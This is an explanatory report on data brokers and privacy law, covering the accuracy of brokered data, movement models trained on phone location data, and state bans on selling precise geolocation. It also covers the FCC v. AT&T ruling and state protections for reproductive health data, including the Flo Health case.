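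Later work suggests that accuracy also depends on who is being profiled. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, ran five field tests with 15 brokers and linked differences in accuracy and coverage to people's socio-economic status. *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, by Neumann and Tucker, examined ads aimed at people who buy technology for their companies. It found that brokers' segments did worse than demographic data that a publisher or advertiser had collected itself, and worse than information about the page on which the ad appeared.

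In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers requested their own data from brokers to study how the brokers responded. Four brokers returned vague guesses about behaviour, with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests. Responses ranged from dozens to thousands of data points. One researcher also received a stranger's personal information.

Brokers may also sell values that nobody measured or estimated. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) studied companies that collect people's details through online insurance quote forms and sell them as "leads". They signed up as buyers on three platforms and bought 396 health insurance leads for about $1,100. None of the platforms properly checked who the researchers were or what they wanted the data for. On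 one platform, QuoteWizard, the researchers filled in the form as an invented customer and bought that customer's details in real time for $4.

QuoteWizard did not ask for height or weight on its form, but its leads included both. About 80% of them listed the same figures, 65 inches and 175 pounds. The researchers' invented customer was supposed to be 70 inches tall and weigh 165 pounds, but that lead had the same 65 inches and 175 pounds, although the rest of the record was accurate. Aged Lead Store, which resells older leads, listed all 200 people whose details the researchers bought as 69 inches tall, 170 pounds and married. Height and weight varied more naturally in leads from the third platform, NextGen Leads. Its records had fields for pregnancy and medical conditions, but the medical conditions field was empty in every lead the researchers bought.

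The effect on a model would depend on how the false values are spread. If everyone in a training set is listed at the same weight, the model can learn nothing from that field and the damage is small. If 80% have a placeholder and the rest have real figures, the model may treat the placeholder as a fact about those people. An insurer that scored applicants one at a time could make the same mistake. Vekaria and colleagues warn that this could affect premiums, but did not observe any insurer using the false figures.

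### Movement models trained on phone data

Each model described so far is built to answer one narrow question about a person. A general movement model instead learns how people travel between places, much as a language model learns how words follow one another. Nobody has to label the data, because the model is trained to predict the next place a person visited, which the data already records. Several recent papers describe models trained on phone data from commercial suppliers.

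Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-to-Synthesis*, trained a model called SeMoFlow on visit records from Veraset, a company that sells phone location data. The records had no names, but each gave the time, the coordinates and the type of place. The model gives every place a code that runs from general to specific, so that cafés in Boston and Chicago can share the first part of their codes. One part of the model plans a person's movements in outline, choosing when the next visit happens and roughly what kind of place it is. At each step it combines two possibilities:

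*p* = (1 − *r*) *p*(explore) + *r* *p*(return)

Here *r* is the model's weight on returning to a kind of place the person has already visited. Another part of the model then fills in the exact places, producing realistic itineraries for made-up people.

The researchers tested SeMoFlow in Chicago, Boston, New York and Pittsburgh, with no phone appearing in both the training and the test data. They generated 30,000 itineraries and compared them with real ones on six measures, including how far people travelled and how soon they returned to a place. A score of 0 on any measure means the real and synthetic patterns are identical. For return visits in Chicago, SeMoFlow scored 0.0020, against 0.0073 for the best earlier model, but in New York an older model called MoveSim matched the popularity of individual places slightly better.

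Training SeMoFlow on some cities also helped it model a new one. When the researchers had only a little data from Dallas, a model already trained on the other four cities reproduced travel distances there much better than one trained from scratch. The gap narrowed as they added more Dallas data.

All six measures compare the synthetic population as a whole with the real one, so a good score doesn't rule out that the model has copied one real person's routine. The researchers published their synthetic itineraries, so if the model did copy a routine, anyone could see it.

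*Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* (2026) describes ATLAS, a model that generates movement trajectories for people of a given age group and gender. Its data came from a smartphone panel run by Similarweb, which is also listed in California's data broker registry, and from surveys in which panel members gave their age and gender. The study used 99,191 trajectories from 9,114 people in California and 76,999 from 3,745 people in Virginia. ATLAS also uses each person's home and work locations, which the dataset blurs to within a kilometre.

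Commercial phone data does not cover everyone equally, which limits what the models can learn. For *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025), researchers obtained GPS records from a supplier that asked not to be named. They trained models on US cities and tested them on cities not in the training data. They concluded that the data is biased everywhere, but the bias depends heavily on location. A correction that works in one city may therefore fail in another.

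Most commercial uses of such models are still proposals. *From Points to Places* (2025) suggests using them to choose sites for new businesses, analyse property trends and recommend places to travellers based on where similar people go. The last use resembles a lookalike model, but it ranks places instead of people.

Phone data can also reach a language model without training, through a prompt that affects the model's answer but does not change its parameters. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), researchers used a shared device identifier to link the movements of people in Shenzhen, China, to personal attributes. A commercial supplier, Moxing Beijing, provided the location data for academic use. The researchers described people's movements in prompts and asked language models to predict where each person would go next. They left device identifiers,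 coordinates, homes and workplaces out of the prompts.

### What generative AI developers do with brokered data

Much less is known about how companies that build chatbots and other generative AI products use brokered data. The 32 brokers that reported supplying generative AI developers did not have to tell California what the developers wanted the data for. Stanford HAI notes that no transparency rule requires detailed disclosure of how developers use such data.

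A developer might use purchased data to train a model. It might instead use the data for retrieval, where the records stay in a database and the AI system looks one up when a user asks a question. For example, an AI assistant for recruiters might fetch someone's work history. The developer can later delete a record from the database without changing the model. Or the developer's sales staff might use the data to find customers. California's registry does not distinguish between these uses.

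The data broker Socialgist sells social media and forum posts, which could be useful for training or retrieval. Clay Labs' sales data seems more likely to help a developer find customers. These uses are guesses based on the brokers' products.

Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) says it is unclear how far data brokers influence AI development, because developers disclose so little about how they build the leading models.

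The movement papers are therefore stronger evidence than the registry that people train generative models on commercial phone data, since the researchers describe both the data and the training. But these academic models mostly generate itineraries, and they provide little evidence about what chatbot makers do. The researchers also modeled location and did not set out to study reproductive health or children.

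## Precise geolocation

Researchers have trained generative models on phone location data, which is now subject to some of the strictest state privacy rules. Since October 2025, five states have begun prohibiting companies from selling precise location data, even with the phone owner's consent. What these bans cover depends on how each statute defines "precise."

### The statutory circle

Under most state privacy laws, location data is precise if it places a person within a radius of 1,750 feet, or 533 metres. California uses 1,850 feet, or 564 metres. The area of a circle is π*r*², which gives:

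- 1,750 feet: π × 0.533² = 0.89 square kilometres
- 1,850 feet: π × 0.564² = 1.00 square kilometres

California's circle covers about 12% more area. At Manhattan's average density, the smaller circle holds about 25,000 residents. A phone's GPS is usually accurate to within several metres outdoors, so raw GPS coordinates fall well inside either limit.

State definitions also differ in whether they expressly cover the location of a device. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2008* (2025) covers data that "accurately identifies" the present or past location of a consumer, or of a device linkable to a consumer. In Virginia, the data must directly identify a person's specific location, according to Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026). A broker whose records contain only an advertising ID could argue in Virginia that they locate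 a phone, not a person. Oregon's wording rules out that argument. Maryland ruled it out in July 2026 by extending its definition to mobile devices and vehicles, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

### Cases near the line

A broker might round its coordinates to two decimal places and call them imprecise. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.11 kilometres, so rounding can move a phone's recorded position by up to 555 metres north or south. At 40 degrees north, the latitude of central New Jersey, it can also move the position by up to 427 metres east or west. If phones are equally likely to be anywhere in the area, about 84% of them lie within 1,750 feet of their rounded position. The rounded data doesn't show which ones do, and Oregon's bill does not say how much of a dataset has to be accurate.

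California's test, in section 1798.140 of its Civil Code, instead covers data used to locate a person within an area no larger than that of a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet, which is 0.999 square kilometres. Coordinates rounded to two decimal places locate a phone within a box of about 0.98 square kilometres in San Francisco and 1.02 in Los Angeles, because lines of longitude are farther apart nearer the equator. Read literally, the definition therefore covers the rounded data in San Francisco but not in Los Angeles. With three decimal places, the box is about a hundredth of a square kilometre, far below the limit.

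A ZIP code usually covers many square kilometres and so falls outside the definition, although a few in Manhattan each cover a single building. An IP address alone usually points only to a city or region, but it reveals more once a broker links it to a street address. Each row of Kochava's feed held both an IP address and a phone's coordinates, so a buyer could learn where a particular home's internet connection was.

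None of these definitions sets how coarse location data must be to be harmless. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2516*, a bill that has not become law, describes a much coarser location for use in ads, either an area with a radius of at least 10 miles or one with online activity from an estimated 5,000 or more users. A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 813 square kilometres, some 900 times the area of the 1,750-foot circle. Data between these two sizes is imprecise under most state laws but could still show which small town someone lives in.

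The definitions also apply to each location separately. A single recorded visit to a bakery counts as precise geolocation, and so does each of the thousands of points in a month's trail, although the trail reveals far more. A trail of imprecise points may not be covered at all, even if averaging them gives a precise location. Suppose a broker's estimate of a phone's overnight location is typically off by 1.5 kilometres, in a random direction each time. Each estimate is too imprecise to meet the definitions, but random errors partly cancel out, so the average of 30 nights is typically off by only 1.5 / √30 = 0.27 kilometres, about half the statutory radius. Averaging would not undo rounding, because rounding moves the same home to the same wrong point every night.

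### Every location or only sensitive places

Legislators and regulators have taken two approaches to location data. One is to list sensitive places, such as clinics and shelters, and restrict data about visits to them. The FTC's orders against location brokers largely follow this approach. So do the voluntary standards that the Network Advertising Initiative, an advertising technology trade association, published in 2022 and updated in 2024, as Proskauer explains. California's AB 45, in force since January 2026, restricts the tracking of people within 1,850 feet of a family planning centre. All five state bans take the other approach, which is to protect all precise location data.

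The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that lists of protected places protect too little. A broker can follow a phone to the edge of a protected zone and pick it up again when it leaves. California's zone is about 1.1 kilometres across, so a car driving straight across it at 50 kilometres an hour would disappear from the record for about 80 seconds. If a phone disappears for two hours and reappears at the same edge, its owner probably stopped inside. The clinic may be the most likely reason in a small town, but the gap reveals less in a city centre, where the same circle may hold hundreds of offices, shops and flats.

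A list also leaves out most of the places a person goes. Business Law Today's *The Power of Place* (2019) argued, before any state had banned sales, that a continuous trail can identify a person and reveal their work, habits and priorities. A phone's regular stops may show where its owner lives and works, where their children go to school, whom they visit and when the house is empty. The home matters most to a data buyer, because an address is usually enough to find a name. A law that protected only clinics would still allow brokers to sell that address.

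The case against protecting every location is that most trips are not secret and some uses of the data are harmless. The Network Advertising Initiative's *AB 1542* (2026), a letter urging California's governor to veto a sale ban, gives the example of a retailer that studies people's movements before deciding where to open a store. The association also argues that location-based ads pay for free apps and help small businesses reach nearby customers.

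The retailer only needs to know how many people pass a site. The letter describes such uses as relying on aggregated data, and according to Proskauer, Virginia's ban does not cover aggregated data. But an analytics firm usually produces those counts from individual phone records, and a ban could stop it from buying them. App developers could count people themselves and sell only the totals, but a small developer may lack the skill, and one app's users may be a poor sample of a city.

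Some research requires data on individual people's movements. SeMoFlow, the movement model trained on Veraset's records, learned from the order in which each person visited places, and aggregate totals would not have preserved that order. New Jersey's law has an exclusion for certain research, according to the National Law Review.

### State rules on consent and sale

Most states with privacy laws let companies sell precise location data if the person consents. They follow a model that Virginia passed in 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority* (2026). In California, a business does not need opt-in consent until a resident exercises their right to limit the business's use of their sensitive data.

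Consent is hard to verify after location data has been resold several times, as the example of Gravy Analytics' suppliers shows. Five states have banned the sale of this data, which avoids the problem because a seller cannot rely on a consent screen that nobody checked.

| State | Law | Ban in force | Covers all sensitive data? | Rule for other uses of location data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Online Data Privacy Act, amended by Chapter 874 of 2026 | October 2025 | Yes | Only if strictly necessary for a product the person requested |
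| Oregon | House Bill 2008, amending ORS 646A.578 | January 1, 2026 | No | Consent |
| New Jersey | A5328 (P.L. 2026, c. 25) | June 30, 2026 | Yes | Consent |
| Virginia | Senate Bill 338 | July 1, 2026 | No | Consent |
| Connecticut | Senate Bill 4 | October 1, 2026 | No | Consent, and reasonably necessary for the stated purpose |

Maryland passed the first state ban, in 2024. The law took effect in October 2025 but applies only to data processing from April 2026 onward. Maryland also has the strictest collection rule of the five. A weather app there may use a person's location to give a forecast, but it may not collect the location just because the data might be useful later, even if the person agrees. In 2026, Maryland also restricted sales of personal data to government bodies that had recently engaged in or supported civil immigration enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *State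 Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up*.

Oregon's ban exempts only the content of communications and data from smart utility meters. According to MediaPost's *Oregon Governor Signs Law Banning Location Data Sales*, the state's 2023 law already required opt-in consent to process location data. House Bill 2008 keeps that requirement for all sensitive data. EFF, however, writes that Oregon does not limit the processing of location data beyond the ban.

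Virginia's governor signed Senate Bill 338 on April 13, 2026. The law bans companies from selling precise geolocation data or offering it for sale, regardless of the notice or choice they give people, according to Mondaq's *From Opt-In to Ban*. But Virginia defines a sale as an exchange for money, while the other four states also count exchanges for "other valuable consideration". An app developer that trades location data for free software may therefore count as selling it in Oregon but not in Virginia. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Bans Sale of Precise Geolocation Data* suggests that Virginia's privacy act may allow some organisations to keep disclosing location data to third parties.

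Connecticut's governor signed its ban in late May. The ban applies to third parties as well as to the business that first collected the data, according to Venable.

New Jersey's bill banning the sale of sensitive data went from introduction to enactment in two days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Brokers & Beyond*. The ban applies to people and companies of any size, including those too small for the state's main privacy law, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New Jersey bans the sale of sensitive data, creates data broker registry* (2026). A company can therefore break the law by selling one New Jersey resident's sensitive data. The law exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, and financial institutions covered by federal privacy law, according to Ogletree Deakins. It also excludes certain insurance, credit-reporting and government activities.

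New Jersey's penalty is $50,000 for each record sold, offered for sale or licensed. Datamasters charged $200 for 5,000 names. Selling a list of that size could bring a $250 million penalty if it held sensitive data on New Jersey residents. For a location feed, the total would also depend on whether a "record" means a person or one logged location of a phone, since a broker may log the same phone dozens of times a day.

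These penalties depend on state officials bringing cases. None of the five laws expressly lets individuals sue, according to EFF, which argues that regulators lack the staff to investigate every violation. In August 2026, privacy advocates asked Maryland to investigate data brokers, alleging that they had broken the state's law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*).

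Immigration enforcement has also driven new bills. Pluribus News' *Immigration crackdown fuels push for location data privacy* (2026) lists eight states, including Virginia, where lawmakers had filed bills on the sale of location data or carried them over from the previous year.

### Delaware, California and Massachusetts

Delaware's governor signed House Bill 380 on September 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, a business may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for the product or service the person requested. The business must also give clear notice and get consent, according to State AG Report's *Delaware Governor Meyer and AG Jennings Sign Data Privacy Legislation*. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, expects that few sales will meet this test. If so, the law will work much like a ban.

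California's legislature passed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of all sensitive data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27. Newsom called the "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. The bill would also have stopped businesses from "sharing" sensitive data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). In California law, that term covers disclosures for targeted advertising even when no money changes hands. California has the most detailed disclosure rules for data brokers of any state, but it still lets them sell precise location data without opt-in consent.

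In Massachusetts, the House voted 146–0 in June for a bill that would ban the sale of precise geolocation data, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). Both chambers have passed a privacy bill but have not agreed on the final text, according to *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, an undated ACLU of Massachusetts appeal to supporters. The unsettled points include whether individuals will be able to sue, which the House version would allow in some cases.

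### What the bans would cost advertisers

Advertising groups opposed the bans in Maryland, Oregon and Virginia. Four national associations told Virginia's legislators in February 2026 that a "sweeping ban" would disrupt practices that help people learn about nearby goods and services, according to Bloomberg Government. The Network Advertising Initiative put the US location data industry at about $5 billion in 2023 and cited a forecast of $16.3 billion by 2032. Those figures come from a report on "location intelligence", which includes software and analysis as well as the sale of phone records, so they don't show how much revenue a ban would remove.

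The association asked California to require opt-in consent instead. It said companies already process health and location data for advertising only after getting "affirmative, informed consent". This may be true of its own members, but the FTC's complaints describe brokers that barely checked what people had agreed to.

Its argument about competition is more persuasive. A large platform can collect its users' locations and sell ads targeted to a certain area without giving the data to anyone. A small publisher usually needs outside advertising companies to do the same, and a sale ban can stop it from passing them the data. The platform could also train a model on its users' movements without selling the data. Virginia's ban on sale alone doesn't reduce this advantage, but Maryland's limits on collection do because they also apply to the platform.

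If a law bans the sale of location data, "most companies are fine," David Stauss, a privacy lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, told Bloomberg Government. He thought a ban on processing the data would cause broader difficulties. His view fits the advertising groups' warnings, since a sale ban may take away a location broker's main product but would not affect a shop or bank that never sells its customers' movements.

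EFF found that several advertising SDKs for Android share a user's location by default whenever the app has access to it, so some companies may be supplying such data without realising it. Whether that sharing counts as a sale would depend on the contract and the state's definition.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on mobile carriers

Mobile carriers can locate a phone without any app, because it connects to their towers. The four largest carriers sold access to customers' locations to aggregators, which resold it to other companies. A Missouri sheriff used one of the resulting services to track people without a court order, according to Wireless Estimator's *Supreme Court rules 8-1*. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, fined the four a total of nearly $200 million over these sales: about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million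 for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint, which T-Mobile had bought.

AT&T and Verizon paid but appealed. They argued that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many federal civil cases, prevented the agency from imposing the fines on its own. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the federal securities regulator could not impose fraud penalties through in-house proceedings. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with AT&T and threw out its fine. The Second Circuit rejected Verizon's challenge, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

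On June 4, 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. The Court reasoned that the FCC's orders did not themselves oblige the carriers to pay, according to ELR's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The orders also did not settle the facts, because the government would still have to prove its case. A carrier that refuses to pay can wait for the Justice Department to sue for the money, and a jury can then hear the case. AT&T and Verizon had instead gone straight to the appeals courts, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026).

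The FCC can therefore keep issuing such fines, but it cannot force a carrier to pay without going to court. The Court ruled on the procedure for penalties and did not create a general rule against selling location data. The decision has little direct effect on brokers that get their data from apps, because the FCC brought these cases under duties that apply to telecommunications carriers. It does not limit penalties under the new state bans either, because the Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury to the states.

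## Reproductive health data

Location data can reveal health information, for example when it shows that a phone spent two hours at an abortion clinic. Medical privacy law usually doesn't protect such records. Since 2023, Washington, Virginia and California have each passed laws that fill part of this gap.

### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

HIPAA binds health care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them, so whether it protects information depends on who holds it. When a woman has an appointment at a clinic, HIPAA protects the clinic's record of it. If a weather app on her phone logs the same visit, the developer can sell that log to a broker without breaking HIPAA, because neither company provides care or works for anyone who does. Scaturro and Zenda point out that HIPAA also doesn't cover a phone's location at an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting.

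Period-tracking apps normally fall outside HIPAA for the same reason. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, lists them with fitness and mental health apps among those the law does not cover. It adds that even a provider's messages to a patient can lack protection if they pass through such an app. HIPAA would normally cover an app that a contractor runs on a hospital's behalf for the hospital's patients.

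The Washington State Legislature gave this gap as its reason for passing the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023). The act's findings state that people expect HIPAA to protect their health data, although it covers only data that specific health care entities collect. Washington's act and Virginia's both exclude information that HIPAA already protects.

### What the three states protect

Washington has the broadest definition. Its act protects "consumer health data", meaning personal information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health. The act lists 13 kinds of such data, including reproductive and sexual health information. This category covers efforts to research or obtain care, and any location that "could reasonably indicate" an attempt to get it.

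Washington's My Health My Data Act protects the state's residents and anyone else whose health data a company collects in the state. It defines "collect" to include buying, keeping and inferring data. Read literally, the act therefore protects a woman in Idaho if a broker keeps her health data on a server in Seattle. A company also collects health data under this definition when its software infers that a woman is pregnant, even if nobody told the company about her health.

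Virginia's law, signed on March 24, 2025 and in effect since that July, covers only reproductive and sexual health. According to Cooley's *Virginia Enacts New Broad Consent Requirement* (2025), it prohibits businesses from "obtaining, disclosing, selling, or disseminating" personally identifiable information of this kind without the consumer's consent. The definition, in the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-198. Definitions*, is unusually detailed and includes ovulation, cramps, basal temperature, hormone levels, the ability to conceive, and whether a person is having unprotected sex. *Virginia Is for Health Privacy Lovers*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the text as broad, like that of Washington's law.

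Virginia's law may not reach every data broker. The legislature put the ban in the state's Consumer Protection Act, which regulates "suppliers", broadly businesses that deal in goods or services for personal, family or household use. The Center on Reproductive Health, Law, and Policy's *Virginia Shield Law Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise describes the rule as binding anyone who engages in a "consumer transaction". A period-tracking app does so, but a broker that sells lists only to advertisers could argue that it does not, because advertisers don't buy mailing lists for household use. A people-search site that sells to individuals would find that argument much harder to make.

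California has no single equivalent of Washington's act. The California Privacy Protection Agency defines reproductive health care data widely, including egg-freezing and vasectomies, but the definition only determines what brokers must declare when they register. The state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act limits what health care providers may disclose, and may impose further duties on some apps. AB 45 restricts the data trade most directly. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 45*, nobody may collect, use, sell, share or keep the personal information of a person who is at a family planning centre or within 1,850 feet of one, except to collect or use what is necessary to provide something the person requested. The act protects everyone, including visitors from other states.

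| | California (AB 45) | Washington | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Any personal information of people at or near a family planning centre | All health data outside HIPAA, with some exemptions | Reproductive and sexual health information |
| Rule for collection | Only what a requested service needs | Consent, or what a requested service needs | Consent |
| Rule for sale | Prohibited | Signed authorization that names the buyer | Consent |
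| Geofencing of clinics | Prohibited for tracking, data collection, notifications and ads | Prohibited for the same purposes | No specific ban in the 2025 amendment |
| Who can sue | Individuals and clinics; only the state over geofencing | Individuals and the state | Individuals and the state |
| Money for a successful claimant | Three times actual damages | Actual damages, which a court may increase by up to $25,000 | Actual damages or $500, whichever is greater, and more for wilful violations |

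### Consent and authorization

In Washington, a company needs a person's consent to collect their health data and separate consent to share it, unless the collection or sharing is necessary for something the person requested. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent.

Selling a person's health data requires their signature on a document that names the seller and the buyer, lists the specific data and explains how the buyer will use it. The document expires after a year, and a company can't make its service conditional on a signature. The rule applies to "any person" who sells health data, so a broker can't rely on consent that an app obtained. To sell a segment of 5,000 women seen at fertility clinics, a broker would need 5,000 signatures, and new ones for a different buyer. Few people are likely to sign, so the rule comes close to a ban for brokers even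 though it allows sales.

AB 45 has no exception for consent. An app may use a California clinic visitor's location to give her directions she requested, but it may not sell that location even if she consents. Virginia's law is the most permissive of the three on sales, since it requires only ordinary consent. It is stricter than Washington's on collection in one respect, because the ban as Cooley quotes it has no exception for data that a service needs to work.

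### Bans on geofencing clinics

A geofence is a virtual boundary that software uses to detect phones inside a place. An advertiser can draw one around a clinic and send ads to everyone who enters. Washington and California both prohibit this around any provider of in-person health care, so the bans cover dental offices as well as abortion clinics.

Washington counts a boundary as a geofence only if it lies within 2,000 feet of the edge of the site. An advertiser who drew the boundary 2,100 feet from the site would fall outside the ban, although the records of individual phones inside it might still be consumer health data. California defines a geofence using its 1,850-foot measure of precise geolocation.

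Brokers often collect location data everywhere, without first drawing a boundary, and later search the database for phones that were at a certain address. Neither definition expressly requires the boundary to operate in real time. Washington's covers technology used "to locate a consumer within a virtual boundary", which seems to include a later search as well as a live alert. A broker could still argue that a database query isn't a geofence.

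California also prohibits selling data to someone who will use it for illegal geofencing, with a penalty of $25,000 for each violation. But if the buyer signs a statement under penalty of perjury that it won't use the data this way, the statement counts as evidence that the seller complied, unless someone rebuts it. Brokers could easily treat this statement as a formality, given how little Mobilewalla checked its suppliers.

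The ban has several exceptions. Hospitals may use location alarms to protect newborns, for example, and reproductive health clinics may use geofences for security. Researchers at institutions that follow federal rules on human subjects may use geofences with informed consent, and labour unions may use them to organise.

### The right to sue

State privacy laws rarely give people a right to sue. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that California's general privacy act gives one only for data breaches, so people with complaints about a broker must usually take them to the regulator.

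The three health laws let individuals sue, but they must prove a loss to recover damages. A woman may be frightened to learn that a broker sold data about her clinic visit, yet have no financial loss to prove. AB 45 triples actual damages, so she would receive none, though she could recover her legal fees and ask the court to order the broker to stop. The advocacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls this a "limited private right of action". Its most useful feature may be that the clinic can sue too, since patients may never find out that anyone sold their data.

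Virginia sets minimum damages of $500, but only a person "who suffers loss" can claim them under the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-204. Individual action for damages or penalty*. Washington enforces its My Health My Data Act through its Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to a person's business or property. According to Washington State Bar News' *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2024), a claimant who proves such an injury can recover attorney fees and increased damages, and claimants can pursue companies with only slight connections to the state.

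### How the definitions apply to four cases

Suppose a woman using a period-tracking app enters the date her last period began. Washington and Virginia both protect that entry. In Washington, the developer may store it without separate consent because the app needs it to predict her next period, but sending it to an advertising company would require consent to share. In Virginia, the developer needs consent even to obtain the date. It might argue that typing the date into the app amounts to consent, but asking first would be safer. AB 45 would apply only if she were at or near a family planning centre. A broker that bought the entry would have to declare to California that it collects reproductive health data, but the developer, as a first party, would not.

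California's rule is the simplest to apply to a phone in a clinic car park, because the owner's reason for being there is irrelevant. AB 45 protects the patient, the friend who drove her, and a courier who stopped for two minutes. It also protects people who live nearby. San Francisco has about 7,000 residents per square kilometre, so roughly 7,000 people are within 1,850 feet of a clinic there, nearly all of them at home or at work. The law is hard to evade, since a broker can't defend itself by saying it didn't know why a phone was there. Full compliance is also difficult for any app that collects more data than it needs.

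In Washington, the location must reasonably indicate an attempt to get health care. Two hours in a clinic's own car park would probably meet that test, but a few minutes in one shared with a supermarket might not. Virginia's wording is looser and covers location that "may indicate" such an attempt. But Virginia protects only "personally identifiable" information, and its definitions section does not define that phrase. A broker that holds only advertising IDs could argue that its records identify phones rather than people, the same objection it could raise under Virginia's separate ban on selling precise geolocation. Washington's act rules out that argument by listing device identifiers as personal information.

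A shop that records the purchase of a pregnancy test on a loyalty card holds protected data in both Washington and Virginia. Washington's definition of reproductive health services includes products and diagnostic testing, and Virginia's covers information about testing that relates to pregnancy. If the customer pays cash without showing a card, the shop has no record to link to her. Neither definition expressly addresses the case where a man buys the test for his partner, so that the record names him but concerns his partner's body.

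An exception in AB 45 lets a shop across the road from a family planning centre collect and use a customer's information to complete a sale, but not keep or share it. Read literally, AB 45 has the odd effect of requiring the shop to delete the customer's loyalty-card record unless another law allows the shop to keep it.

If a retailer's software labels a customer as pregnant based on purchases such as unscented lotion and a large handbag, Washington and Virginia both protect that label, even though the purchases alone are not health data. Virginia covers reproductive information that a company derives from "non-health-related information", including "algorithmic data". Washington covers any information that a company processes to associate a person with a health condition, including through machine learning. The same receipt can therefore be health data for one company and an ordinary record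 for another, depending on how each uses it. The word "associate" also suggests that Washington covers wrong guesses, which matters because most of the people on a pregnancy list may not be pregnant. AB 45 does not cover such a guess unless the shopper was near a family planning centre.

### What data brokers sold about clinic visits

Journalists and a senator revealed the two best-documented sales of reproductive health data. Both involved location data, which a broker could have sold without thinking of it as health data.

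Gueorguieva and colleagues write that a week's worth of data on visits to Planned Parenthood clinics sold for $160 in 2022. At that rate, a year of data would cost about $8,300, which a small campaign group could afford. The sale is not evidence that the buyer identified any patient.

In the second case, an anti-abortion group called The Veritas Society used phone location data to aim messages at people who had visited Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. After The Wall Street Journal reported on the group, Senator Ron Wyden began investigating the data broker Near Intelligence in 2023. In February 2024, he asked the FTC and the federal securities regulator to act against Near. According to Techdirt's *Wyden* (2024), his office found that the broker's data had helped the group send what he called misinformation to "people at hundreds of Planned Parenthood locations across the United States".

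These findings come from a senator's staff, not a court, though they build on separate reporting by a newspaper. A campaign of this kind needs only a rule-based segment of phones seen at certain addresses, not a model that predicts who is pregnant or considering an abortion. Washington and California would now prohibit such a campaign around clinics in those states.

### Flo Health and the companies whose code was in its app

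The largest legal case over reproductive data involved a first-party collector, Flo Health, rather than a data broker. Flo's popular period-tracking app contained software kits from Meta, Google and the analytics firm Flurry. Users alleged that Meta's kit recorded their answers to questions about their last period and whether they hoped to become pregnant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*.

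The data did not include users' names, but the FTC said it was linked to an advertising identifier, as MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reports. Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019 and settled with the FTC in 2021. The settlement required Flo to tell customers what it had shared and to get their permission before sharing health information again.

Users also sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California certified a nationwide class for claims against Flo, and a group of Californians for claims against Flo, Google and Meta. Google, Flo and Flurry settled. Meta went to trial and argued there was no proof it had obtained the data intentionally. In summer 2025, a jury found that Meta had violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping and eavesdropping.

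Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict that September, finding that the jury had enough evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Overturn Menstrual-Data Wiretapping Verdict* (2025). The plaintiffs then asked for $5,000 for each class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). That would total $5 billion for every million members. Meta was preparing to appeal, according to Grande's *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (2025).

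In autumn 2026, Judge Donato said he would approve the settlements, which total $59.5 million, but would cut the lawyers' request for $19 million in fees by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Meta's liability is separate from these settlements. Labaton Keller Sucharow, which represents the plaintiffs, updated its case summary, *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, on June 30, 2026. The summary's headline listed the jury verdict and the $59.5 million in settlements, but no sum for Meta.

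The plaintiffs won against Meta under an old eavesdropping law rather than a health privacy statute. They demanded $5,000 each regardless of what any user had lost, whereas a successful claimant under AB 45 receives a multiple of her actual damages. Class actions over health data may therefore continue to rely on wiretapping law even in states with newer statutes. Wiretapping law applies more readily to a company whose code records what people type into an app than to a broker that only bought the records afterwards.

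### Planned Parenthood and BabyCenter

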